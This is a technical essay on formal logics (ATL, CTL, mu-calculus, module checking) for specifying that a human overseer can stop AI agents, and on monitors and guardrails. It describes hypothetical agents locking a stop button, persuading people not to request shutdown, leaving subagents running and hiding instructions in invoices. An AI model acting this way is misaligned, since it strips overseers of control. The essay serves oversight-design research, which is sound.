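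These formulas grow fast. If A has two moves, Φₖ₊₁ contains two copies of Φₖ, so Φ₁₀ written out in full contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of Φ₀ at the innermost level. With the four joint moves of P and Q, it contains 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 copies. This length is not the real difficulty, though, because repeated parts can be shared. *Quantified CTL* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) distinguishes the size of a formula written in full from the size of the smallest graph that represents it, in which equal parts appear only once. For ten steps, such a graph needs one node for each Φₖ plus a few for the moves, and a model checker can evaluate each part once.

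For any one finite model, we can choose k large enough that the time limit makes no difference. Each repetition of the algorithm either adds a state or ends the search, so in a model with n states Φₙ₋₁ is true exactly where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is. With the moves recorded, CTL can therefore distinguish two finite models whenever a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ can. But CTL seems to lack a single formula that works for models of every size. If the company adds review stages until a stop takes k + 1 rounds to go through, H can still stop the payment, but Φₖ is false at the start, so someone has to notice the change and write a longer formula.

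A language that can define a set of states by an equation avoids this. The μ-calculus, a temporal logic with an operator for this purpose, has the formula

μZ.(φ ∨ ⋁ₐ (EX a ∧ AX(a → Z))).

The symbol μ picks out the smallest set Z that equals the expression in brackets, as the ATL algorithm does. Where players take turns, there is a simpler version. As Jamroga and Murano point out, such a model does not need the moves if its states carry the name of the player whose turn it is. If "own" is true when it is A's turn, the formula becomes

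μZ.(φ ∨ (own ∧ EX Z) ∨ (¬own ∧ AX Z)).

*Bounded Game-Theoretic Semantics for Modal Mu-Calculus and Some Variants* (2020) gives a formula for a two-player game in which one player tries to reach a goal. That player needs at least one successor state from which it can force a win when it is its turn to move, and needs every successor to be such a state when it is the opponent's turn.

### Why CTL* cannot do this

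The μ-calculus contains CTL*, and Dam (1994) notes that it can express more. Showing that unlimited ability is among the things CTL* cannot express takes a separate proof, which comes from the algebra of trees. *Wreath Products of Forest Algebras, with Applications to Tree Logics* (Bojańczyk, Straubing and Walukiewicz, 2012) considers Boolean expressions written as trees, with 0 or 1 at each leaf and "and" or "or" at every other node. It proves that no CTL* formula picks out the trees that evaluate to 1.

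Such a tree is also a game in which the players take turns, starting at the root. The coalition chooses a branch at each "or" node, its opponents choose at each "and" node, and the coalition wins if play ends at a 1. An "or" is true if at least one of its parts is, and an "and" is true if all of them are, so the tree evaluates to 1 exactly when the coalition can force a win. A CTL* formula that expressed unlimited ability would therefore distinguish true expressions from false ones, which is impossible.

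The idea of the proof is that CTL* looks at one path at a time, while the value of an expression depends on how many paths fit together. Take the expression

(□ ∧ □) ∨ (□ ∧ □),

with four blanks to fill with 0 or 1. Whatever we put into one of the blanks, we can still make the whole expression true or false with the other three. If the blank holds 0, for example, we can make the other bracket true or false as we like. Now put a copy of this expression into each of the four blanks, and continue until the expression is m levels deep. It has 4ᵐ blanks, and we can fix any m of them and still produce either value with the rest.

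Next, we consider a formula that divides all possible paths into m kinds and tests only which kinds the tree contains. We go through the kinds in order, and whenever filling some blank would produce a path of a kind not yet in the tree, we fill it that way. After we fill at most m blanks, the tree contains every kind of path it could ever contain, so the remaining blanks cannot change the formula's truth value. But we can still fill them to make the expression either true or false, so the formula gives the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

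CTL* formulas can also contain other CTL* formulas, and most of the work in the paper is showing that this does not help. Bojańczyk and colleagues prove the result for a more expressive logic that can count paths up to any fixed number.

Their trees are finite, whereas the runs here never end. We can make the trees' paths infinite by letting each leaf repeat forever. The labels on a run then stop changing once it reaches a leaf, so CTL* can already express about the finite path anything it can express about the infinite run.

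CTL* has no formula for unlimited ability even when labels record the moves as well as whose turn it is. In a tree with two branches at each node, recording the moves means labelling each node as a left or right child. *Some connections between universal algebra and logics for trees* (Bojańczyk and Michalewski, 2017) reports that first-order logic cannot pick out the true expressions even with this information. First-order logic quantifies over the nodes of the tree, and on finite trees it can express everything that CTL* can, so CTL* cannot pick them out either.

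The same paper contains a useful positive result. If "and" and "or" alternate at most some fixed number of times, first-order logic can pick out the true expressions, however large they are. So the difficulty comes from how often the turn changes hands, and long games as such are no obstacle. Suppose the coalition moves for as long as it likes and its opponents then make all the remaining moves. An ordinary CTL formula expresses the coalition's ability to reach a goal:

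E(own U (goal ∨ (¬own ∧ AF goal))).

An emergency procedure with one handover might fit this pattern. An overseer who responds to agents round after round does not.

### Quantified CTL

Another way to extend CTL is to let formulas quantify over labels. In quantified CTL, ∃p.φ is true if some way of attaching the label p to states makes φ true, and ∀p.φ is true if every way does. Laroussinie and Markey give the example ∀z.(z → EX z), which is true at a state exactly when the state has an arrow to itself. Without such an arrow, attaching z to that state alone makes z → EX z false there.

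A strategy can be a label too. For H, who has two moves, let s mark the states where the strategy is to play "stop". Then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped becomes

∃s.(AG(s → EX H:stop) ∧ A(G(s ↔ X H:stop) → F stopped)).

The first part rules out markings that assign H the move "stop" where that move is unavailable. In the second part, G(s ↔ X H:stop) is true on the runs where H always follows the strategy, and all of these runs must reach stopped. The second part is a CTL* formula, but Laroussinie and Markey prove that adding quantified labels to CTL or to CTL* gives equally expressive logics.

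The meaning of ∃s depends on where the labels go. If they go on the model's states, s represents a memoryless strategy. If they go on the tree of all possible histories, the strategy can depend on the history. Guelev uses the tree and represents a strategy by labelling the nodes its moves lead to. This works because each node records the moves that produced it, so a set of nodes determines a set of moves.

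Quantified labels also solve the problem with Boolean expressions. Bojańczyk and Michalewski explain that one can guess the set of nodes whose subexpressions are true, then check the guess at each node against its children. Quantified CTL can express guessing a set, which CTL* cannot. Laroussinie and Markey show that quantified CTL is as expressive as monadic second-order logic, the standard logic that quantifies over sets of states.

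A label stays in place while we evaluate the rest of the formula, so a formula can use the same strategy in several places or combine strategies that different players have chosen. Strategy Logic, which quantifies over strategies by name, needs this. According to Laroussinie and Markey, every model-checking problem for Strategy Logic translates into one for quantified CTL. The translation requires a list of the players and their moves, which a given model supplies. It fails when the problem is to decide whether a formula is true in at least one model, because no model is given to supply the list. That problem is decidable for quantified CTL with labels on the tree but undecidable for Strategy Logic.

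The first proof still applies. On the plain transition system, without labels for H's moves, every quantified CTL formula has the same truth value for both payment designs, as does every CTL* formula.

### Putting the game in the question

So far, the formula has had to express the whole requirement. In the older work on supervisory control and program synthesis, part of the requirement comes from the question being asked, which is whether a controller or program that satisfies the formula exists. In supervisory control, an engineer may look for a controller that achieves any LTL goal, not just one that keeps a machine safe.

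Let H's moves be the controllable ones and let the goal be F stopped, which is an ordinary LTL formula. H can guarantee the goal in design 1 but not in design 2. The LTL formula states only the goal, so whether H can guarantee it has to be asked separately. ATL includes that ability in the formula, and Alur and colleagues write the basic control problem as ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe.

Two related problems translate into ATL* in the same way. *Realizability* asks whether program synthesis can succeed for an LTL formula ψ, which is equivalent to checking ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ in a model that allows every sequence of inputs and outputs. *Receptiveness* applies to a system that must obey a safety condition at each step and also achieve ψ in the long run. The system is receptive if, after any finite safe run, it can still achieve ψ whatever the environment does. The ATL* formula for this is AG⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ.

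Receptiveness shows what ATL adds here. Its game starts after an arbitrary stretch of ordinary behavior, so asking the control question once, at the start, does not cover it, and researchers defined a separate problem. The stop-button requirement AG(pending → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped) has the same structure. Without ATL, an engineer would have to ask the control question at every state and label the states where the answer is yes. An ATL model checker does this automatically, however the games are nested.

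### Module checking

Module checking assigns each state either to the system or to its environment. Each time the environment is to move, it may block any of its options as long as at least one remains. These choices remove branches from the tree of possible runs, and the system passes if the formula is true in every tree that can result.

Jamroga and Murano illustrate this with a cash machine whose environment is an endless line of customers. The formula EF deposit is true in the model because a customer can deposit money, but it fails under module checking because the line may consist of people who never want to deposit any.

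Jamroga and Murano proved that even ATL* cannot express CTL module checking. Researchers had assumed for years that ATL covered module checking as a special case, although the known running times gave them reason to doubt this. Module checking for the supposedly weaker CTL can take exponential time, whereas the ATL algorithm needs only linear time.

Their proof uses two small systems. In one, the first step leads to either of two middle states, and in each of these the environment decides whether p holds next. The other system has only one middle state. ATL* cannot separate them, because the players have the same abilities in both. Now take the CTL formula

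AX EX p ∨ AX EX ¬p.

With one middle state, the formula is true because the environment must leave at least one option open there, so p or ¬p remains possible. With two middle states, the environment can leave only p open in one and only ¬p open in the other, which makes both halves of the formula false.

Two features of module checking cause the difference. First, the environment's choice is permanent. Once it has cut off some branches, we evaluate the entire formula on what is left. In ATL, a strategy lasts only until the next ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ inside the formula, where evaluation returns to the full model. Second, the environment can leave several options open, while an ATL strategy allows exactly one move. Jamroga and Murano show that a variant of ATL* with permanent, many-option strategies matches CTL* module checking exactly. Permanence alone is enough to separate all the systems that module checking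 separates, but they conjecture that it is not enough to express every module-checking question.

Conversely, CTL module checking does not cover everything ATL can express, and *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) describes the two as incomparable. Jamroga and Murano combined them in *Module Checking of Strategic Ability* by extending module checking to ATL formulas. In *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*, Bozzelli and Murano (2017) report that the combination is strictly more expressive than either CTL module checking or ATL model checking. They also correct an earlier claim about its complexity, reporting that module checking for ATL is no harder in the worst case than for CTL, but that for ATL\* it is exponentially harder than for CTL\*, with a triply exponential worst-case running time.

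The combination matters for a requirement such as ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid. If we change design 1 so that P and Q act first and H then answers in a separate state, the ordinary ATL formula is still true, because H could stop the payment. With H as the environment, it fails under module checking, because we must also consider the tree where H never uses the stop button, and there P and Q can force the payment through. Module checking therefore imposes the stricter requirement that the agents be unable to force a payment even if the human never intervenes.

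### What "cannot" means here

Whether temporal logic can express ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped has no single answer.

| | Moves erased | Moves recorded |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and CTL* | no | within a fixed number of steps, or for one finite model at a time |
| μ-calculus and quantified CTL | no | yes |
| LTL goal in a control question | the question makes no sense | yes |

Temporal logic fails outright in the left column because a transition system without moves omits the facts that make one payment design safer than the other. A better language would not help. Once the model includes those facts, CTL and CTL* are less limited than the claim "temporal logic cannot express ability" suggests. They only lack a single formula for ability that works for systems of every size when the turn can pass back and forth without limit. An engineer can get around this by using a more expressive temporal logic, or by keeping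 the formula in LTL and asking whether H has a strategy to achieve it. Either way, someone has to specify which choices belong to H.

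## Two arguments that runs are all that matter

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no use for ATL. The sceptic might argue that software makes no choices, because a deployed agent does whatever its program and weights determine. They might also argue that we can observe only what happened, not what a player could have done. If either argument is sound, engineers can write every safety requirement as a requirement on runs.

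### The fixed-policy argument

The argument from fixed policies has three steps:

1. A deployed agent follows a fixed policy, a rule that determines its next move, or the probability of each possible move, from what it has seen so far.
2. If all the players follow fixed policies, there is nothing left for anyone to choose.
3. If there is nothing left to choose, a requirement can only concern the runs that the policies produce.

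Step 2 is hard to dispute. A deterministic policy is a strategy in ATL's sense, so if every player follows one, only one run is possible. If we delete all the other moves from the model, every coalition has exactly one strategy left. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true for every coalition A if ψ is true on that run, and for none otherwise. If some policies are random, we get a probability for each set of runs instead, and a requirement might be that the payment goes through with probability below 1%.

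The argument still largely holds if only the software is fixed and the human is free to choose. Suppose that in design 2 of the payment example P always submits and Q always flags. Deleting their other moves leaves H as the only player with a choice, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is equivalent to the CTL formula EF stopped. Both are true here because H's stop works in any round where Q flags.

We can also fix a policy without changing the model. *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) uses a version of ATL\* that evaluates each formula relative to strategies that some players have already adopted. When we check whether A has a strategy, players outside A keep any strategies they have adopted. In design 2, H can stop the payment if Q has adopted the strategy of always flagging, but not if Q has adopted the strategy of always passing.

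### Updates, injected instructions and other people's agents

The first step is the weak one. In design 2, H's stop button works only as long as Q keeps flagging, and Q's supplier may release a new version that passes routine payments. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes such changes as a normal part of software development, in which companies release software in stages and third-party components change without notice between stages. After such an update, H can no longer stop the payment, although nobody has changed the payment system. The ATL formula would have been false even before the update, because it leaves Q free to do anything.

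A fixed policy can also leave someone a choice. An agent that reads invoices may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in one of them. The policy is a function of what the agent reads, so whoever writes the text can choose any move that some text would trigger. If one invoice makes P submit and another makes it wait, the author of the invoices effectively has P's two moves, so the model should put the author in P's place.

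Agents that belong to other companies raise a similar problem, since their owners can replace them at any time and need not reveal how they work. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) lists such secrecy, along with logic that comes from machine learning, among the reasons why engineers may have no model to check. One way to narrow down the possibilities is to assume that the owners have goals. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) studies *rational verification*, which asks whether a temporal property holds on the runs that rational players could produce. The property concerns runs, but which runs are relevant depends on what the players were able to achieve by acting differently. In one version, the relevant runs are those where no group of players could change its strategies together and be sure of doing better, whatever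 the others then did. Gutierrez and colleagues express this condition in ATL\*.

The stop button exists only to give H a free choice. Perhaps people follow fixed policies too, but the company does not know H's policy when it writes the requirement, and it wants to allow for objections nobody has thought of yet.

### "All runs" and the right buttons

The sceptic can drop the assumption of fixed policies and still conclude that runs are all that matter. The sceptic can use a model that allows every agent every move it might conceivably make, and require the property on all runs. This covers updates, injected instructions and other people's agents, because the model already includes the runs of whatever policy an agent turns out to have. This reply is correct for many requirements. If a purchasing system must never pay a supplier under sanctions, AG ¬bad is the right formula, and it implies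 every other version of "never bad" in the chain.

It does not work for the stop button. AF stopped is false in both payment designs, because "all runs" includes those where H does not want to stop anything. The requirement should hold whatever moves P and Q make, but only when H chooses suitable moves.

In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Leslie Lamport (1998) asks why anyone would want to prove that a user can press the q key and a q may then appear on the screen. It seems enough to prove that a q appears if someone types it, and that no q appears otherwise. In a comment on the paper, Lamport applies this to cash machines. We want a customer who presses the right buttons to be certain to receive the money. Requiring only that withdrawals be possible is too weak, because it is also possible to get money without having an account, if a meteorite hits the machine.

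The meteorite objection applies to EF but not to ATL, because customers have no strategy that makes a meteorite fall. The point about buttons is more serious. For H it gives the earlier LTL requirement G(H:stop → stopped) and a second requirement that the button is available whenever a payment is pending. Both are safety properties. Lamport observes this about the second kind, which requires that an action is always possible right now. Together they imply ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped at pending. For an ordinary stop button, the two requirements are probably a better specification than the ATL formula, because H needs to know which button to press.

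Lamport's version names a particular strategy, whereas ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ requires only that some strategy work. The person writing the requirement can name a strategy if they know one. A company that asks several vendors for a purchasing system may not know one, because each vendor's controls will be different and the systems may not exist yet.

Inability requirements are harder to translate. The formula ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid requires only that each joint strategy of P and Q can fail, and different strategies may fail for different reasons. In design 1 we could write down H's strategy of stopping immediately, but the inspector in the inspection game has no such strategy.

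Lamport does think possibility properties are useful for checking that a model is sensible. If no run of the model contains a button press, the model is wrong. To prove that something always remains possible, the paper restricts the system's steps so that they lead to it. In its example, a system has two numbers, x and y, that start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, may change y by 1 instead. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, Lamport restricts the steps so that x moves toward 0 and, once it is there, y moves toward 17. This restricts every choice in the system, so in a game it would prove only what all the players can do together. A proof of what H can do alone may restrict only H's moves.

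The fixed-policy argument therefore succeeds for a large class of requirements. ATL adds something only when one party must have a response to whatever the others do, and nobody can write down that response in advance. This includes requirements that a group be unable to do something, because for every plan the group could follow, the others must have some moves that would defeat it.

### What a run shows about ability

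Now suppose that the players do have choices, and that a payment has gone through. The log shows that P submitted, Q passed and H allowed. H could have stopped the payment in design 1 but not in design 2, and the log is the same in both. No program given only this run can determine whether the system satisfies ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped. The sceptic concludes that an ability requirement has no use once the system is in operation, because no run will ever count as a violation.

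The example illustrates a general theorem that Achilleos and colleagues state for a variant of the μ-calculus. A monitor that sees a single run can catch the violations of a formula only if the formula is equivalent to one with no "or" and no statement that some step can happen. The earlier formula for ability in one step, ⋁ₐ (EX a ∧ AX(a → φ)), has both. Aceto and colleagues show the problem with "or" using the requirement that a system be unable to do a or unable to do b. A system that can do both violates this requirement, but a monitor that reported a violation after seeing a would also report one for a system that can do only a, which satisfies it.

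Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, work out what one run implies about ATL formulas. If the run achieves ψ, then ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ψ is true. If it violates ψ, then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is false. Nothing follows about coalitions of some but not all agents, which are the ones ATL was designed for.

Ferrando and Malvone sometimes claim more than this. They interpret a failed run as showing that the agents cannot reach the goal without cooperating, and in their soundness proof they infer that all the agents together cannot reach it. Neither inference is valid. In design 1, a run that ends in paid violates G ¬paid, but H alone can guarantee G ¬paid.

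Several runs together can show more than a single run can. Suppose we test design 2 twice from pending, and P submits and Q passes both times. H stops in the first test and allows in the second. Both runs end in paid, which is final. If those are H's only moves, the two runs together refute ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped. In design 1, we can prove the formula with four tests in which H stops, one for each joint move of P and Q. A monthly test of the stop button is a small version of this experiment.

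These tests assume that the system starts in the same state each time and that the same moves always have the same result. Achilleos and colleagues find that such assumptions matter in general. Two runs, one starting with a query and the other with a closure, are enough to refute the requirement that a server which can receive a query cannot also close the connection. Another requirement is that after a query, a server which can answer it cannot allocate more memory. A run with a query and then an answer, and another with a query and then an allocation, do not refute this requirement if the server may have been in different states after the two queries. Software agents often have memory and random behavior, so a few successful tests may be weak evidence about the next case.

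The observability argument is therefore right about a monitor that watches one live run. But engineers can also get evidence about an ability requirement by checking it against the design before deployment and by testing it separately.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can also intervene. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterized the policies that a monitor can enforce if it sees each action just before it happens and can terminate the system. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, summarizes the result as showing that all such policies are safety properties of runs.

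Basin and colleagues show that some safety properties are not enforceable either, because a monitor can observe some actions but not prevent them. For example, a monitor can enforce a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. But it cannot enforce a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, because it cannot stop time from passing when no delivery has been made.

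So no monitor can enforce ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped directly. But a monitor can give H an ability that the design lacks. Suppose we add to design 2 a monitor that blocks every payment from the moment H presses stop, including one submitted in the same round. The monitor can enforce this because "no payment once H has pressed stop" is a safety property and payments are actions it can block. H can now guarantee G ¬paid by pressing stop in the first round. We know this from reasoning about the monitored system, and could not learn it from the logs of days when H presses nothing. The monitor still doesn't ensure that the payment ever reaches the state "stopped", since the payment may stay pending forever.

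A monitor can also rely on abilities calculated in advance. A model checker labels the states from which H can still force a stop, and the monitor reports when the run leaves those states. Ferrando and Malvone's tool works similarly, checking parts of an ATL formula on parts of the model and leaving the rest to a monitor. It returned a definite verdict in more than 80% of tests on randomly generated models. However, the monitored part of a verdict covers only what all the agents can do together or what happens whatever they do, so the figure does not measure how often the tool determines what H can do.

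Each entry in a log can also record which steps were possible at that point, as in earlier work that Achilleos and colleagues mention. If the payment log records whether the stop button was active in each round, a monitor can check that too.

### Specifying a set of strategies

*Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, KR conference, 2026) takes a position between the sceptic's and ATL's. In its setting, a manager gives tasks to several autonomous agents but does not fully control them. The manager sees only runs and cannot inspect the agents' strategies, since the agents may be machine-learning systems. But the manager's specifications for the agents are about strategies.

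Each agent controls some atomic propositions of its own and makes each of them true or false in every round. The model fixes who moves at the same time within a round and who moves after seeing whose moves. There are two kinds of specification for an agent v:

- Enforceᵥ(φ) is the set of v's strategies that make the LTL formula φ true whatever the other agents do.
- Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of v's strategies that make φ true provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ assigns to it.

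The sets in Θ are themselves specifications of these two kinds, so assumptions can be nested. An agent may rely on another agent's goal and on what that agent assumes about a third. The assumptions may also be false, as when agent 1's specification assumes that agent 2 has one goal but agent 2's own specification contains another.

The formula ⟨⟨v⟩⟩φ is true exactly when Enforceᵥ(φ) has at least one member, which means that v can guarantee φ. The specification also requires v to use one of the strategies in that set.

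The central step is a lemma that replaces assumptions about strategies by sets of runs. Let Cns(Θ) be the set of runs that can occur when all the other agents use strategies allowed by Θ. Then a strategy of v enforces φ under the assumption Θ if and only if it enforces

Cns(Θ) ⇒ φ

with no assumption at all. To see why, take a strategy that enforces φ under Θ, and any run that it allows. If the run is outside Cns(Θ), the implication is true. If it is in Cns(Θ), there are permitted strategies for the others that would produce exactly this run, so φ is true on it. Conversely, if a strategy enforces the implication and the others keep to Θ, the run is in Cns(Θ) and φ must be true.

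Aminof and colleagues use this lemma to build an automaton that recognizes the runs consistent with a specification. The *guardrail problem* is to build a monitor for agent v that reads the run round by round and raises an alarm once no strategy v is allowed to use could have produced the run so far. They turn the automaton into this monitor by finding the states from which it can no longer accept any infinite run and making those the alarm states.

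The alarm also shows that v is responsible for the violation. One round earlier, v's behavior was still consistent with some permitted strategy, which v could have kept following whatever the others did, so v's own last move caused the violation.

### A small example

In each round, P decides whether to pay and, at the same time, H decides whether to object. P's goal is never to pay in a round where H objects, written G ¬(pay ∧ object).

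Without any assumption about H, the only strategies in Enforce_P(G ¬(pay ∧ object)) are those that never pay, because H might be objecting whenever P pays. This specification is safe but useless for a purchasing agent.

Now suppose H agrees to object from the first round or not at all. H may withdraw an objection, but once H has been silent for a round, H stays silent. In LTL this is G(¬object → G ¬object), and P's specification becomes

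Enforce_P(G ¬(pay ∧ object), Enforce_H(G(¬object → G ¬object))).

Since H alone controls the objections, Cns(Θ) is the set of runs where H never objects after a silent round. By the lemma, P has to guarantee that no payment coincides with an objection in any run in this set. P must therefore wait until H has been silent for one round, and may pay at any time after that.

The guardrail automaton for P needs only three states. It starts in "no silence yet". If P pays in that state, the automaton moves to "alarm". If P waits and H is silent, it moves to "silence seen", where nothing P does can raise an alarm. If P waits and H objects, it stays in "no silence yet". The table shows whom the guardrails for P and H would report in four short runs.

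| H in rounds 1 and 2 | P in rounds 1 and 2 | Payment during an objection | Reported, no assumption about H | Reported, with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent, silent | pays, waits | no | P in round 1 | P in round 1 |
| silent, silent | waits, pays | no | P in round 2 | nobody |
| objects, objects | waits, pays | yes | P in round 2 | P in round 2 |
| silent, objects | waits, pays | yes | P in round 2 | H in round 2 |

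In the first row, nothing bad happens, but P is at fault because it took a risk. An LTL monitor for G ¬(pay ∧ object) would report no violation. So a single run can show that P is not following a strategy that guarantees the goal, even though it cannot show that P has no such strategy.

In the last row, P pays during an objection, and H gets the blame for objecting late. If the run continues, P may keep paying against H's objections forever without triggering an alarm, because H has broken the assumption and the implication is true whatever happens next. An assumption about the human is therefore dangerous in a safety specification. Here the company could avoid it by changing the order of moves so that P sees H's decision before it acts. P can then guarantee its goal by paying only when H is silent.

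### Cost, and the limits of the guardrail

Aminof and colleagues prove that four problems are 2EXPTIME-complete:

- deciding whether any strategy meets a specification;
- producing such a strategy;
- checking that a property holds on every run where all the agents keep to their specifications;
- deciding whether a given finite history violates a specification.

This means the time needed can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the length of the specification, and no algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case. Ordinary LTL synthesis is equally hard, so nested assumptions don't make the problem harder by this measure. These bounds hold for a fixed number of agents.

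Aminof and colleagues avoid Strategy Logic partly because its formulas are about strategies, which nobody can observe. Strategy Logic can express the synthesis problem if all the agents move at the same time, but the resulting algorithm uses automata on trees and takes exponentially longer than theirs. Covering the other problems would also require extending the logic to agents that move in turn within a round and to the finite histories that a guardrail reads.

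The framework does not allow circular specifications, in which P assumes that H follows H's actual specification and H assumes that P follows P's. If H has more strategies, P's task can only get harder, so P may have fewer strategies, and H may then have more. Repeating the calculation can make the two sets grow and shrink forever. Even when a stable solution exists, there may be several, and Aminof and colleagues compare agreeing on one to choosing among Nash equilibria.

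Guardrails also miss violations of liveness properties. If P's goal is F pay, P can violate it by never paying, and no guardrail will ever flag the violation.

With this framework, the company can turn H's ability into a duty for P by giving P the goal G(object → X G ¬pay), which means that P never pays after a round in which H objected. If P's strategy enforces this goal, H can prevent all payments from the second round on by objecting in the first. P's guardrail raises an alarm at the first payment after an objection. But until H objects, an agent that would ignore objections behaves just like one that would respect them, so the guardrail cannot distinguish them.

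## Requirements that someone can always stop or finish something

A system can violate an ability requirement for years without trouble, as long as the other parties happen to cooperate. For example, a Gigamax processor may reach its memory cell every time only because the others keep releasing it. The ATL version of the requirement rules out that dependence, which the CTL version allows.

Alur and colleagues mention another advantage of the ATL version, which is that it still holds when a component becomes part of a larger system. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, then so does any larger system that contains it, because the ability already holds against everything the surroundings might do, and whatever an engineer adds can only do some of those things. EF φ does not carry over in this way, because it may depend on a helpful move that the actual surroundings never make. So if H can stop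 the payment whatever the other agents do, H can still stop it after the company replaces those agents. This holds only if the new agents are limited to moves already in the model, since a new kind of move can remove H's ability to stop the payment.

### Three formulas for a stop button

Suppose a human H oversees a single agent, and an agent that has stopped stays stopped. "Press" is true in the states that the system enters when H presses the button. Each of these formulas could pass for "H can always stop the agent":

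- AG EF stopped: from every reachable state, some run leads to a stop.
- AG(press → AF stopped): every press leads to a stop.
- AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped: in every reachable state, H has a strategy that leads to a stop whatever the agent does.

AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped implies AG EF stopped, since a strategy that guarantees a stop allows at least one run with a stop. No other formula in the list implies another, which leaves six possible combinations of truth values. Each occurs in some design:

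| Design | AG EF stopped | AG(press → AF stopped) | AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button is always available and one press stops the agent | true | true | true |
| One press stops the agent, but the agent can lock and unlock the button | true | true | false |
| H must press in two successive rounds | true | false | true |
| The agent sees each press and decides whether to stop | true | false | false |
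| There is no button and the agent never stops | false | true | false |
| There is a button but it has no effect | false | false | false |

The obvious objection to AG EF stopped is that it is true even when the agent decides for itself whether to stop, because the agent might comply. AG(press → AF stopped) can also be true for a bad reason, since it holds in a design without a button, where nobody can press anything.

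The lockable button is more worrying because H can lose control even though both temporal formulas are true. Suppose a press still works in the round when the agent sets the lock. H can stop the agent by pressing at once, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true at the start. But if H lets the agent work, the agent may lock the button, and from then on H depends on the agent to unlock it. The AG in front of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped rules this design out.

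With the two-press button, AG(press → AF stopped) is false because H may press once and then let go. Whether that is a fault depends on the machine. Requiring two presses prevents accidental stops, but the ATL formula would also be true if stopping took forty different moves in the right order, which would be impractical in an emergency.

### Naming the strategy

The best argument for staying with temporal logic starts from that last point. Lamport's advice was to name the right buttons, and for a stop button this takes two CTL formulas in a model that records the moves:

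AG(¬stopped → EX H:press)

AG(H:press → AF stopped)

They mean that H can press the button whenever the agent is running, and that pressing it works. As with the payment's stop button, together they imply the ability and also specify what H should do. The lockable button fails this test because H cannot press it while the lock is on.

H:press records H's own move. If an engineer instead used a label that the software attaches when it registers a press, both formulas could be true of a system in which the agent can block every press before the software registers it. EX would then mean only that some combination of moves leads to a registered press, and the agent need not make its move in that combination.

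If the label is correct, the company can test the button, and the requirement covers accidental presses as well as planned ones. A deadline is also easy to add. AF stopped and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped both allow the agent to run for another million rounds, whereas AG(H:press → AX AX AX stopped) requires it to be stopped three rounds after a press.

Deadlines are especially important in asynchronous systems, where a scheduler picks one player to act at each step. If the scheduler can pass over H forever, H can guarantee nothing. Alur and colleagues therefore add fairness constraints, which exclude runs where the scheduler passes over a player forever. These constraints restore H's ability to guarantee that something eventually stops or finishes, but a fair scheduler may still delay H's turn by any finite number of steps. An emergency stop should probably have priority over the agents' work instead of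 relying on fairness.

### What would happen if H pressed

A model can include only the presses that we expect from H, or all those that H could make. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out a closely related distinction using probabilities. In their model, an agent first makes some decision that may influence the human. The human then requests a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, the agent decides whether to obey, and S = 0 means that it has shut down. They call the agent *obedient* if

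P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here do(H = 0) means that we intervene to make the human request a stop, whatever they would otherwise have done. The weaker condition P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0 requires only that the agent never keeps running after a request that actually occurs. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. If the chatbot always talks people out of asking it to stop, but would ignore them if they did ask, it satisfies the weaker condition and fails the stronger one.

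The formula AG(press → AF stopped) has the same weakness if the model contains only the presses we expect. We can remove this weakness by making the press a move that is always available. Even then, the formula tests only whether one fixed policy obeys the press, whereas ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped requires that H can force a stop whatever moves the agent makes, including those it would make after an update.

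Carey and Everitt also distinguish the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because the agent may have created subagents that keep running after it stops. The label "stopped" should therefore be true only in states where the agent and everything it has started have stopped.

A further condition, which they call *caution*, is that shutting the agent down does the human no harm on average. Without it, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. None of the formulas for the stop button addresses this, but a small change helps:

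AG((¬stopped ∧ ¬harm) → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬harm U (stopped ∧ ¬harm)))

This means that as long as there is no harm, H can stop the agent without causing any on the way. The condition is about certainty rather than averages, and it doesn't cover harm after the stop. CTL can express a similar condition for a named button. Carey and Everitt also require the human to request a shutdown whenever one is needed, which depends on what the human can see.

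### When no one can name it in advance

Sometimes the right response depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent's job runs on one of three servers in a line, numbered 1 to 3. In each round, H announces a server to close, the agent may move the job to a neighboring open server, and the announced server then closes for good. A job on a closing server stops. H may close at most two servers.

H can always stop the job by closing server 2 first. If the job hasn't stopped by then, it is stuck on server 1 or server 3 with no open neighbor, and H closes that server next. The second move depends on where the agent went, so this strategy can't be written as a fixed sequence of buttons.

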